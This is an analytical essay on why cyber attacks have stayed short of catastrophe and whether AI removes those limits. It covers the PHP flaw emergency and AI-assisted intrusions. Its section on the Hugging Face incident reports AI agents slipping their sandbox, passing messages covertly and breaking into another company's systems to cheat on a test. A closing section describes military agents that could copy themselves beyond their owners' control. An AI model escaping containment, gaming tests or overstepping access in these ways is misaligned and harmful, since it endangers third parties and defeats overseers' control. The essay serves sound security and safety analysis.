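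A modeller might build such a scenario by multiplying the number of businesses affected by the days they are offline, the loss per business per day, the share of lost sales that never comes back, and a factor for the effects on suppliers and customers. The estimate would be 7.6 times the true loss if all five numbers were 50 per cent too high, and about an eighth of it if all five were a third too low. Past events could help to correct the assumptions, but none has been remotely as large as the events being modelled. Johansmeyer thinks the results have little credibility because they extrapolate so far from so little data.

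The scenarios also estimate the loss if an attack succeeds, not the chance that one will. Lloyd's called its blackout scenario improbable but technologically possible. A newspaper that prints only the trillion-dollar figure leaves out how unlikely the blackout is, which is more important than the size of the loss.

The historical record doesn't refute the scenarios either, because 27 years is a short time to look for a rare event. How rare it is depends on how the sizes of losses are distributed. If they follow a power law, as is often assumed, each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by a constant factor. That factor is about four in the best fit to the 24 losses, using Computer Economics' figures for the three disputed worms. Extending the curve to larger losses gives a $1 trillion event about once every 90 years, so there would be a 73 per cent chance of not seeing one in 27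 years.

With mi2g's large losses left in Johansmeyer's figures, the curve falls more slowly, and a $1 trillion event is expected about once every 40 years. Exaggerated losses therefore make a much larger loss easier to believe, so they don't only strengthen his case, as he suggests they do.

Both numbers come from extending a curve to losses at least 14 times larger than any on the list, so neither is a forecast. A curve that dropped to zero at $200 billion would fit the 24 events about as well. Choosing between those curves requires knowing what has kept attacks from getting bigger.

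## Why attacks stayed limited: the competing explanations

The best-supported explanation for why no attack has become a cyber catastrophe is that destructive computer attacks are slow to prepare and often fail, and victims can usually repair the damage quickly. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for this. But these limits mostly make attacks less useful to governments that want something in return, and they would do less to stop an attacker who didn't care about the consequences. Fear of retaliation has probably also helped to protect the United States.

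### Whether it counts as war

The best-known sceptical argument depends on the definition of war. In "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent (able to kill somebody), instrumental (a way to force an enemy to do something) and political. No computer attack had met all three conditions, and Rid thought none was likely to. He classed the attacks on record as sabotage, spying or subversion.

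Stone (2012), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, accepted Rid's account of the record but rejected his definition of war. His main example was two American air raids in 1943 on Schweinfurt, a German town that made ball bearings. The raids killed 203 and 276 people on the ground, but the Americans were aiming at the factories. Stone argued that if war means killing people and sabotage means breaking things, the raids would count as sabotage, and so would much of modern Western warfare. A computer attack that only breaks things could therefore be an act of war. He also answered the objection that typing isn't force, arguing that a computer can turn a few keystrokes into a great deal of violence, just as a stiletto's sharp point turns a gentle push into a deep wound.

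Stone's Schweinfurt example is weaker than it looks, because Rid required only that an act be potentially lethal to somebody, and the raids killed 479 people on the ground. Stone needed a case in which an attacker destroys something important without endangering anyone.

Whether cyber attacks count as war is a separate question from how much harm they can do. A worm that erased the records of every American bank might kill nobody and so fail Rid's test, but it would be a cyber catastrophe. A hacked crane that killed one enemy soldier could pass the test while doing far less harm. Lucas Kello, whom *Correspondence* quotes, complained that thinking in terms of war hides the growing range of harm that falls between war and peace. Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council agreed with Rid about the term but not about the danger. Breaking Defense's *Cyberwar Is Over Hyped* (2013) reports that Healey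 would not speak of cyber war until somebody had died, but thought deaths became more likely as networks controlled more generators, aircraft and cars.

*More Attacks Less Violence* (2013), Rid's answer to Stone, makes the more useful point that code can't hurt a human body directly. An attacker who wants to kill has to take over a machine that can kill, so the possible harm depends on what the machine can do and what other safeguards surround it. This limit is physical rather than a matter of definition. However, hospital patients can also die because a machine they need has stopped working.

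### Whether it pays

Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought Rid's argument risked being of only academic interest. In "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013), he asked what an attacker would gain.

Gartzke began by observing that the ability to hurt people is a poor predictor of doing it. Any driver waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians in front of the car, but pedestrians cross anyway because drivers have no reason to hit them. Governments do sometimes have reasons to use force, mainly to coerce or conquer an enemy, but Gartzke argued that computer attacks are bad at both.

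Cyber coercion fails because the attacker has to keep the weapon secret. A government that threatens to shut down a rival's phone networks must prove that it can, and the proof shows the rival what to fix. By contrast, the United States lost little by revealing its stealth aircraft, because other countries were slow to counter them. If the attacker is anonymous, the victim also doesn't know whom to give in to.

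Conquest by computer attack fails because the damage is usually temporary. Gartzke imagined Japanese planes at Pearl Harbor dropping bombs that disabled ships for only a few days or weeks. Japan would have started a total war and gained almost nothing, unless it was ready to invade the American mainland before the ships were working again. He concluded that computer attacks are worth making only alongside conventional force, so they should appeal most to strong states fighting weak ones, and a country that nobody can invade has little to fear from them.

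The actual attack on Pearl Harbor is a problem for this argument. Gartzke himself calls it a prodigious failure of grand strategy, because Japan overestimated the damage it would do and underestimated the American reaction. A government may launch a pointless cyber attack after a similar miscalculation, and a terrorist group may not care about the balance of power.

If Gartzke is right, serious computer attacks should accompany invasions. The attack on Viasat's modems, an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine, fits well. So does Nitro Zeus, an American plan to shut down Iran's air defences, communications and power grid in a war, though the United States never carried it out. The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 fit less well, because there is no evidence that Russia coordinated them with its army. They achieved very little, as Gartzke would expect. His theory is therefore better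 at explaining why such attacks achieve little than at predicting whether anybody will make them.

### Slow, weak or out of control

Lennart Maschmeyer, who correctly predicted that computer attacks would add little to Russia's invasion, offers a more technical explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers secretly exploit weaknesses in someone else's system to make it do things its designers did not intend. Maschmeyer argues that this method forces them to choose between speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control is the hackers' command of the system and of the consequences.

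Hackers who hurry have less time to learn how the target works, so they may miss something. The more machines they hit, the more likely they are to be discovered or cause an accident. Keeping careful control of an operation takes time and usually means choosing fewer or less sensitive targets. Maschmeyer tested these trade-offs against five Russian operations in Ukraine.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Control |
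|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disabled computers days before the vote | Staff restored them from backups within about 20 hours |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout | Engineers restored power within 6 hours |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout, with a failed attempt at lasting damage | Engineers restored power within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a very large scale | Spread far beyond Ukraine |
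| BadRabbit (malware), 2017 | 12 months | Mild effects on few machines | Spread only as far as intended |

Much can go wrong in these operations. The 2015 operation began when somebody at a power company opened one of the hackers' emails. The hackers took five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen months to learn how to operate them. All the companies discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, but none acted on it. In 2016 the hackers didn't notice that the equipment reversed network addresses, so part of their attack sent commands to the wrong places.

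Only NotPetya measurably hurt Ukraine's economy. Russia's greatest gain of the period was Crimea, which it took in 2014 using local allies and unmarked soldiers and, as far as anyone has found, no help from hackers.

The five cases support the trade-off less clearly than Maschmeyer suggests. He counts 31 months for the 2016 attack, but he starts from the emails of May 2014 and so includes the 19 months spent on the first blackout. The extra work took 12 months, the same as BadRabbit. He also rates the 2016 attack as the most severe kind because of what the malware might have done, although the blackout was shorter than the one the year before. Judged by results, the hackers achieved less despite spending longer. That is good evidence that such attacks often fail, but it doesn't show that the hackers gave up one quality to gain another.

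Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that studying single operations misses the most dangerous kind, in which one action reaches many victims. Through SolarWinds, for example, Russian spies gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited more than a hundred. Worms also spread quickly because so many computers share the same flaws. Healey also thought that governments had held back because the world was fairly peaceful, and that a desperate government might not.

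Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that larger attacks are harder to control, and asked what Russia would gain by shutting down an internet it also uses. He thought the limits would hold even for a government that abandoned all restraint. A hacker who is discovered may lose the weapon, whereas a bomb is just as powerful when the victim knows it is coming.

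Maschmeyer's theory explains well why cyber attacks are of limited use to attackers, but it is a poor explanation of why they have done limited harm. Attackers need control to achieve a goal, but an attack can do enormous damage without it. NotPetya did the most damage of the five because its makers lost control. By Maschmeyer's own test, a fast, severe and well-controlled operation would count against his theory, but a runaway worm that caused a catastrophe would not. Healey's observation from 2013 is more reassuring. He noted that no attack had yet been both widespread and lasting, as a cyber catastrophe would have to be.

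### What Stuxnet required

Stuxnet shows how much work it can take to break machinery with software. The worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the fast-spinning centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. According to Maschmeyer, it took about five years to develop.

The security researcher Max Smeets describes the preparation in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. The attackers mapped the plant, then rebuilt its equipment using centrifuges that had belonged to the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi, and repeatedly tested their code on the replica. Programmers couldn't have done this alone, because somebody had to understand the centrifuges. One version of the attack interfered with valves, and another changed how fast the centrifuges spun. The failures looked random, so the Iranians thought they had made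 mistakes, and some scientists lost their jobs.

If two of the most capable states needed years to damage one plant with Stuxnet, almost nobody should be able to wreck dozens of power stations on the same day, since each station has its own layout and equipment. However, much of the work on Stuxnet went into hiding it and making sure it broke only the intended machines. An attacker who didn't mind being caught could skip some of that work, and plants that use the same equipment would need less separate study. If hackers wrecked machinery at several differently built plants after a few months' work, that would show Stuxnet was a poor guide to how hard such attacks are.

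### Weapons that expire and damage that can be undone

A program that exploits a software flaw may stop working as soon as the target's owner installs a patch or replaces the machine, whereas a shell can be stored for years and still explode. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyber weapons lose their power to do harm in a way that other weapons don't, and that this favours great powers. He suggests it may also help explain why governments have used these weapons less than they have hacked to spy.

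However, the owner of a weapon that will soon expire also has a reason to use it now. Kallberg thinks a government that found a way to cripple the United States would save it until it served some larger plan. But other hackers would probably find the same weakness, and a vandal among them wouldn't wait. On this reasoning, if nobody has used such a weakness, that suggests there isn't one. The step about the vandal is doubtful, because someone who finds a flaw still has to learn how to exploit it, and few vandals would be patient enough. Sandworm needed fourteen months to learn to work the Ukrainian controls after reaching them.

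Cyber weapons may also expire slowly. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that an attacker can reuse a weapon until the victim notices the attack, finds the flaw, and writes and installs a patch. WannaCry and NotPetya are strong evidence for this, since both exploited a flaw that already had a patch.

Smeets gives a second, legal explanation. In the interview he notes that the military cyber commands of Germany and the Netherlands need a parliamentary mandate to attack and can't operate in peacetime. People who are never allowed to practise are hard to recruit, train and keep. This may explain why many democracies have done so little, but not why Russia and North Korea, which face no such restriction, haven't done more.

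Reversibility is a better-supported explanation, since recoveries in Ukraine were quick. But the speed of recovery depends at least as much on the victim as on the attack. The Ukrainians could still work their old equipment by hand, and one copy of Maersk's access database happened to survive. A company that had removed its manual controls, or kept its backups on the wiped network, would recover far more slowly. Recovery would also take much longer if an attacker wrecked machinery, as the hackers near Kyiv may have tried to do in 2016.

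### When services fail

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Sean Lawson argues that even a long loss of power or water should do far less harm than cyber-doom scenarios suggest. Most of these scenarios assume that panic and looting would follow, and then social breakdown. Lawson draws on military history and the sociology of disasters to argue that people seldom panic when infrastructure fails, and that societies rarely collapse. Instead, people improvise and help one another. He wants policies that help communities cope by themselves, and thinks the scenarios encourage centralised, military ones.

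Evidence from the Second World War supports Lawson, because people in German and Japanese cities mostly kept going to work despite the bombing. People also stayed largely calm during the 2003 blackout in North America. There are exceptions, such as the widespread looting in New York during the 1977 blackout, but Lawson's claim is about what usually happens.

His argument is much stronger against predictions of social collapse than against predictions of mass death. Hurricane Maria cut off electricity across Puerto Rico in September 2017, and some homes had no power for almost a year. Society didn't collapse, but the island's government adopted an estimate of 2,975 deaths. The blackout can't account for all of them, because the storm also blocked roads and damaged hospitals. Still, many people can die even when everyone around them behaves well. Puerto Rico also received help from the mainland,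 and an attack that disabled a whole continent would leave fewer places able to send help. The best evidence would come from long failures over large areas, but there have been few.

### Three conditions

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, combines several of these explanations. *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, sets out three conditions that together have kept cyberspace harmful but not catastrophic.

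The first explanation is that people don't rely entirely on computers for their safety. In August 2023 Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident. Airlines cancelled or diverted a great many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely, because pilots and controllers had other ways to communicate. Similarly, trains are supposed to stop when signals fail. Martin treats healthcare as the main exception.

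His second condition is that only a few actors have the most destructive tools. Almost anybody can carry out a simple attack, but operations like Stuxnet, or Russia's sabotage of the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, need skilled people, hidden infrastructure, organisation and some luck. The states that can manage this also have a lot to lose. The third condition is that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. For instance, both sides scan the internet for unpatched computers, and the result depends on who scans better and whether owners act on the warnings.

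The first condition has the best evidence, because accidents test it regularly. A computer failure that crashed several airliners, whether accidental or deliberate, would be strong evidence against it. The third condition describes the record more than it explains it. Attackers have never gained a general advantage, and Martin infers from this that defence has roughly kept up, so the condition can't also explain why attackers never gained one.

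The leak of the NSA's tools was a rough test of the second condition. In 2017 it led to WannaCry and NotPetya but not to a catastrophe, which suggests that attackers need both good tools for breaking in and the knowledge to do something terrible with them. It is also some evidence for Martin's view, because states caused the worst of the damage even though many criminals could now use the same tools. It doesn't show whether AI will supply the missing knowledge.

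### Deterrence, luck and Volt Typhoon

A less comforting explanation is that some states could cause a cyber catastrophe but have chosen not to because they fear retaliation. If so, their restraint could end in the first week of a major war.

The best evidence for this reading is Volt Typhoon's long presence in American infrastructure. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *We Aren't Clashing into a Cyber Pearl Harbor* explains that the group, which the United States links to China, avoided detection by using legitimate tools already on the victims' computers. China denies responsibility, and its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center has called the story a false-flag operation by the United States and its allies. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the United States assesses that China could launch devastating attacks on critical infrastructure but probably wouldn't outside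 a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan.

If the American account is right, China thinks such access is worth years of effort, which is hard to reconcile with the view that attacks on infrastructure are useless. The effort is consistent with Gartzke, who expected attacks to accompany a war, and with Kallberg, who expected an attacker to wait. It fits the idea of expiring weapons less well, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is using a stolen password and ordinary tools. But access isn't the same as the ability to do damage, since the hackers might still have to learn how each plant works, and the owners have been looking for them since they were discovered.

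Deterrence is very hard to test. *Beyond Punishment* even argues that nobody can verify or falsify the claim that it works, because it happens in the mind of a person who then does nothing. But we can look at cases where it was clearly absent. Russia has fired missiles at Ukrainian power stations since 2022, so neither law nor fear of retaliation was stopping it from causing blackouts there. If restraint had been the main reason earlier cyber attacks were small, much larger ones should have followed. Hackers are known to have caused only one blackout there since then, and it mattered little compared with the missile strikes.

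This is the best evidence that technical limits matter more than restraint, at least in Ukraine. It applies less surely to the United States, because Ukraine had eight years of practice, a lot of foreign help and a power grid that people could run by hand. Nothing comparable has tested what China could do to American infrastructure.

Luck has made some incidents smaller, as with the web address that halted WannaCry and the programming mistake in the 2016 attack near Kyiv. But if luck were the main explanation, the record should include several attempts at a catastrophe that failed by chance. The 2016 attack comes closest, and it targeted one substation. Governments may be hiding other failures, but victims and security companies publish so much that many large attempts are unlikely to have stayed secret.

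### War by accident

All these explanations concern a deliberate attack and the damage it does directly. The Freeman Spogli Institute article argues that the greater danger is a "Cyber Sarajevo", named after the city where an assassination in 1914 set off the First World War. In this scenario, a country finds intruders in its capital's power grid and can't tell whether they are spying or preparing an attack. The public demands retaliation, treaties draw in allies, and a war nobody wanted begins. Soldiers and missiles would cause most of the deaths, so reversibility and Maschmeyer's trade-off would offer no protection.

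The article proposes that allies wait 72 hours before invoking collective defence. It also proposes rules that forbid hackers to cross from a company's office network into the systems that run its machinery. The second proposal is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that spying can't be told apart from preparation for an attack, because an intruder who moves from billing records to pump controls gives the victim at least a hint that an attack is being prepared.

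The main objection is that countries discover intrusions all the time without going to war over them. Some people called the attacks on Estonia and the SolarWinds operation acts of war, but governments didn't treat them that way, and players in war games have been similarly cautious. This is only moderately reassuring, because Europe also got through several crises before 1914 without a general war. A better test is an ambiguous intrusion when leaders are already close to fighting. Solar Sunrise in 1998, when some officials suspected Iraq, was such a test, and investigators had time to find the teenagers responsible.

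## Whether AI removes the limits on cyber attacks

AI has made breaking into computer networks faster and has let people with little skill do it. So far, attackers have mostly used AI to spy, steal and extort money. No attacker is known to have used it to wreck machinery or cut off an essential service for long. This is somewhat reassuring, but the record is short, and the best models can already do some of the work that used to slow attackers down.

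Ciaran Martin asked in 2025 whether his three conditions would survive AI. He thought people could preserve the first, not relying entirely on computers for safety, simply by choosing to. The third, that defenders can use the same tools as attackers, should also hold if defenders keep up. He was most worried about the second, that only a few actors have the most destructive tools. In his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, he wrote that AI "does not create magical new weapons", but makes some attacks better, cheaper and easier. China and Russia have reasons to hold back, whereas terrorist groups that want destruction for its own sake do not, and they have long wanted such tools. Martin's precedent is Pegasus, a phone-spying program of a quality once limited to leading states, which the NSO Group sold to a wide range of customers. (The company denies selling it improperly.)

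### More people can break in

In the autumn of 2025, well-informed people still doubted that AI could carry out cyber attacks by itself. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier described the results of early attempts to have AI break into a network unaided as "not great". John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI thought an AI that could get into the most secure systems would be close to matching human abilities in general.

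Schneier's remark was out of date within months. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's Claude model against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers got into only a small number of the targets. Claude also made up passwords and presented public information as secret.

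Some security specialists were sceptical of this account, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The percentage is certainly imprecise, since choosing a target may take a person an hour and matter more than thousands of automated requests. Other attackers' later actions are better evidence that the method worked.

Criminals had already begun to use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes how someone with only basic coding skills sold ransomware written by AI. In the year to March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity, and about two-thirds of them had used AI to make attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

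Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Chinese group's way of working had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated. One criminal broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attacker went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A Russian spying operation stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic says investigators can no longer tell a state from a lone criminal by how sophisticated an attack is. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is common.

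The clearest case of an apparent newcomer came from South Korea, where somebody attacked at least nine banks in late September and early October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the attacks exposed personal data on at least 68,000 people. According to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a 26-year-old in southern China who had used Claude and a free Chinese program for testing security. The suspect had asked Claude where people usually sell Korean data, which an experienced data thief would probably know.

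A professor quoted in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) estimated that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on the scale of the Korean bank hacks. But the damage was limited because the attacker reached only supporting networks with weaker security, not the banks' core systems. Another expert warned that the thefts might have been a test for something larger.

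Comparing these hours and days with the 19 months that Russian hackers spent preparing the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 would be unfair, because the hackers spent most of that time learning the controls, while a data thief has little left to do after reaching the database. The case closest to physical damage involved criminals who broke into an energy company and told the company that they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. If that was true, AI had helped them get from stealing data to controlling equipment, but Anthropic doesn't report that they used that control.

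Most of the people who have gained wider access also have no use for a catastrophe. Anthropic describes the cyber attackers who used its models as suspected state groups, criminals who wanted money, and politically motivated individuals. Extortionists need victims who are still able to pay, and spies lose their source of information if the target stops communicating. Anthropic does not list the terrorists who most worry Martin. A larger pool of attackers is more likely to include such people, though nobody can say how much more likely.

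These cases probably also understate what AI can do. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards. It may have missed some, but if it didn't, all these attackers were using weaker models. ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software, gives one measure of what stronger models can do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once by July 2026, and some of the other 198 may have no solution. But success on this test is little evidence that a model could run a campaign against a power company.

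### The PHP emergency

Martin's third condition faced a severe test in October 2026. The programming language PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites. In 2024 a developer on the PHP project noticed signs of a fault in how the language behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody knew how to attack it and every proposed repair had drawbacks, so the work stalled. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), the project has since admitted that this was an organisational failure.

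On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began using OpenAI's tools to search PHP for flaws, at the PHP Foundation's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that within two weeks a Calif researcher had found that an old flaw could let an outsider take control of a server, and that OpenAI's own researchers found the same thing that day. People still mattered, because a human decided where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004, according to the consultant Daniel Card in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

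The repair took two months because it required changing the core of the language. The PHP project planned to publish it on 22 October so that everybody could install it at the same time, but the news leaked on 20 October. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, one of the people who had posted the news apologised and said nobody had told them it was secret. Calif then accidentally published a video of the attack working. Chainguard, a software supplier, released a repaired version more than six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix before most users could install it. The project moved its own release forward to 21 October.

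TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks within two hours of the announcement, and that the total later passed a million. But on 26 October, Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported only one confirmed success, against decoy servers that a researcher had set up to attract attacks. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, checked the evidence and agreed that the attack was real.

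The same day, the security company Dream reported a more serious campaign. According to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, hackers had taken over 24 firewalls (devices that filter a network's traffic) in four countries, along with an internal server. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. Dream found signs that the hackers used AI-assisted tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. Palo Alto Networks, which made the firewalls, had by then withdrawn its suggestion that hackers had used the PHP flaws to break into a European government body. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a few confirmed break-ins.

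Fast patching can't be the whole explanation for this result. Palo Alto Networks had identified more than 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations, according to Business Today's *What is PHP*, and many owners must have been slow to patch theirs, as owners usually are. The attack was also hard to carry out. Servers differ in how they arrange their memory, so an attacker usually has to adapt the attack to each one.

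Hacktron tested how well AI could do that adapting. The leading models did it in hours, while the openly available models it tested could not do it. This is one company's test of one flaw, but it suggests that the best models can already overcome an obstacle that helped keep the October emergency small. The safeguards on those models and the open models' lag behind them then helped hold attackers back. OpenAI calls this lag the "Defender's Window", and Hacktron expects it to shrink.

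Two facts make the outcome look a little worse. According to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026), Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before PHP announced the flaws, so at least one attacker knew about them early. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* reports that one form of the attack could steal passwords without leaving traces. Thieves often use stolen passwords weeks later, so some victims may not know yet. The article also describes a theft that apparently needed no new flaw. Somebody used a small company's legitimate access to a Danish register to take data on 8.8 million people, and an anonymous hacker said the way in was a former employee's leaked password.

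In the PHP case, AI sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. A fault known for two years became a working attack in two weeks, and the repair then took two months. Between July and the emergency, the PHP project also published fixes for 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Schneier argued in Transformer that AI will favour defenders in the long run, because a flaw that a defender finds gets fixed, although he called the period before then "kind of scary". He may be right about the long run, but his argument assumes that someone has time to fix the flaws.

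### Switching things off

In October 2026, precautions by website owners interrupted far more services than attacks did. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists the Wikimedia Foundation, parts of the BBC's website, the telephone company Orange in dozens of countries, and 32 British government services. In the Netherlands, the disruption affected hospital websites and DigiD, which people use to log in to public services. Australia's cyber security agency took down the website that carried its advice about the flaws.

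This fits Martin's first condition fairly well. Most of these were websites that people could manage without for a day or two. It also shows that a flaw in one widely used program can interrupt many services at once before anyone has exploited it on a large scale.

Repairs can cause failures too. Officials found no evidence that an attack caused the outages of November 2026. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on patching, at a time when organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The aviation fault grounded aircraft across the country, which was expensive but was the right response to the failure of a computer that helps to guide them.

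A patch reaches many machines at about the same time, so a faulty one can cause disruption on a scale few attackers have managed, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024. If AI keeps finding serious flaws every few weeks, owners will have less time to test each patch before installing it. Such accidents may well become more common even if attacks don't get worse. Most would be easier to undo than sabotage, because the people responsible would want to help.

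Martin calls keeping people in control a straightforward choice, and gives the example of driverless cars. Ten years ago, people predicted that human drivers would be gone from the roads by now, but they remain, mainly because societies took the time to build confidence that driverless cars were safe. Human control is harder to guarantee for infrastructure, because thousands of separate companies decide whether to keep the hand controls on a pump, whereas a government can license cars. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, say that existing infrastructure often lacks a manual fallback, largely because of the cost or because owners trust their outer defences. Ukraine's quick recoveries depended on such a fallback, and a country that gave it up to save money might not notice the loss until it needed to recover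 from an attack.

### A break-in nobody ordered

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network and spread through it over a weekend. The company didn't know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

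OpenAI had been running models on ExploitGym. The models were supposed to have no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, but they got around both restrictions and began leaving messages where other agents would find them. Agents that were stuck on a task then looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks discussed in the messages were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

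The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they had read about a stricter way of marking the test. OpenAI wasn't using that method, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others called the activity unethical and refused to join in, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

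The damage was small. The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data and some of its passwords and keys, and the company found no sign that they had altered its public models or data. In another such case, Australia said in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal in June, according to The Business Times.

These incidents are evidence about loss of control, and they are real cases similar to the imagined one in which a water company's own agent breaks into its control system. They are weaker evidence about misuse, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. For the same reason, some of the explanations for why attacks stayed limited don't apply, including Gartzke's and deterrence. An agent looking for test answers has no political aim, and there is no country to retaliate against. It would still face technical limits,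 and it had no reason to wreck things, since that did not help with its task.

Hutchins draws a more ordinary lesson. According to Enikos (2026), a Greek news site relaying a Politico article, he said OpenAI knew the model was very good at exploiting software flaws and prompted it to do so with reduced safeguards. He said the company then failed to put enough barriers between the agents and the internet, or to watch the agents closely enough to step in.

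OpenAI's findings largely support him. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message system and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI missed several such warnings, according to the summary of its report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company also had software that monitors what models write as they reason, but did not run it on these tests. It says the version in use by August would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the protections in the public version of ChatGPT reduced the tendency to compromise other systems more than 100-fold in some cases.

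OpenAI nevertheless calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. This is compatible with what Hutchins says, since poor containment matters so much only because the models can now do serious damage. Known precautions would probably have prevented this break-in. It is still worrying that a leading company with every reason to take them did not, and OpenAI expects many other developers to have comparable models soon.

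The incident also gives mixed evidence about defence. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI's help and had begun to contain it before OpenAI got in touch. It then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. But the restrictions that slow down attackers can also slow down their victims. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so it had to use an openly available model.

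### Military agents

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, make the most direct case that AI could turn cyber attacks into a catastrophe. They worry that a military program could plan and carry out attacks with no human involvement, then escape its owners' control. They think this could happen long before anybody builds an AI much more intelligent than people. They concede that there is no public evidence that anyone has used such a program. They call a risk catastrophic if the losses would be enormous, even if the probability is low or unknown.

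In 2025, Dubber and Lazar judged that AI tools could already complete every stage of a cyber attack alone, or nearly so, except the last, in which the attacker carries out the operation's aim. They treat the remaining work as mostly a matter of joining the parts together. Events have since supported their judgment about the early stages, but their description makes the last stage sound easier than it has been. To attack a power station, the attacker must know how to make that particular station fail, and this kind of knowledge is what took Sandworm and the makers of Stuxnet so long to acquire.

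They also argue that states will aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening civilians is a good way to coerce a rival. A small country might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government, which they compare to the "dead hand" systems of nuclear strategy. Gartzke's objection to cyber coercion applies here too. A secret dead hand deters nobody, but a government that proves its agent works also shows the enemy what to repair. This should make the weapon less attractive, but governments may build it anyway, as they have built other weapons of doubtful value.

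The most original part of the argument is about what happens if control fails. An agent that copied itself onto computers around the world would not run out of fuel or ammunition, as a rogue drone does. Defenders would have to find every copy, and could never be sure they had. Dubber and Lazar admit that a large model spread over scattered machines would run slowly and be harder to hide, but regard these as problems engineers can solve.

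They reject the objection that such agents would be too fragile, noting that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage although neither worm could adapt. This is good evidence that such agents could spread, but weaker evidence that they could cause a catastrophe, because most victims of those worms restored their systems. Copying a large model might also create conspicuous traffic, but they point out that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of well-funded companies without anyone noticing in time. They expect a ban to fail because nobody could verify it and because code leaks, as the NSA's tools did.

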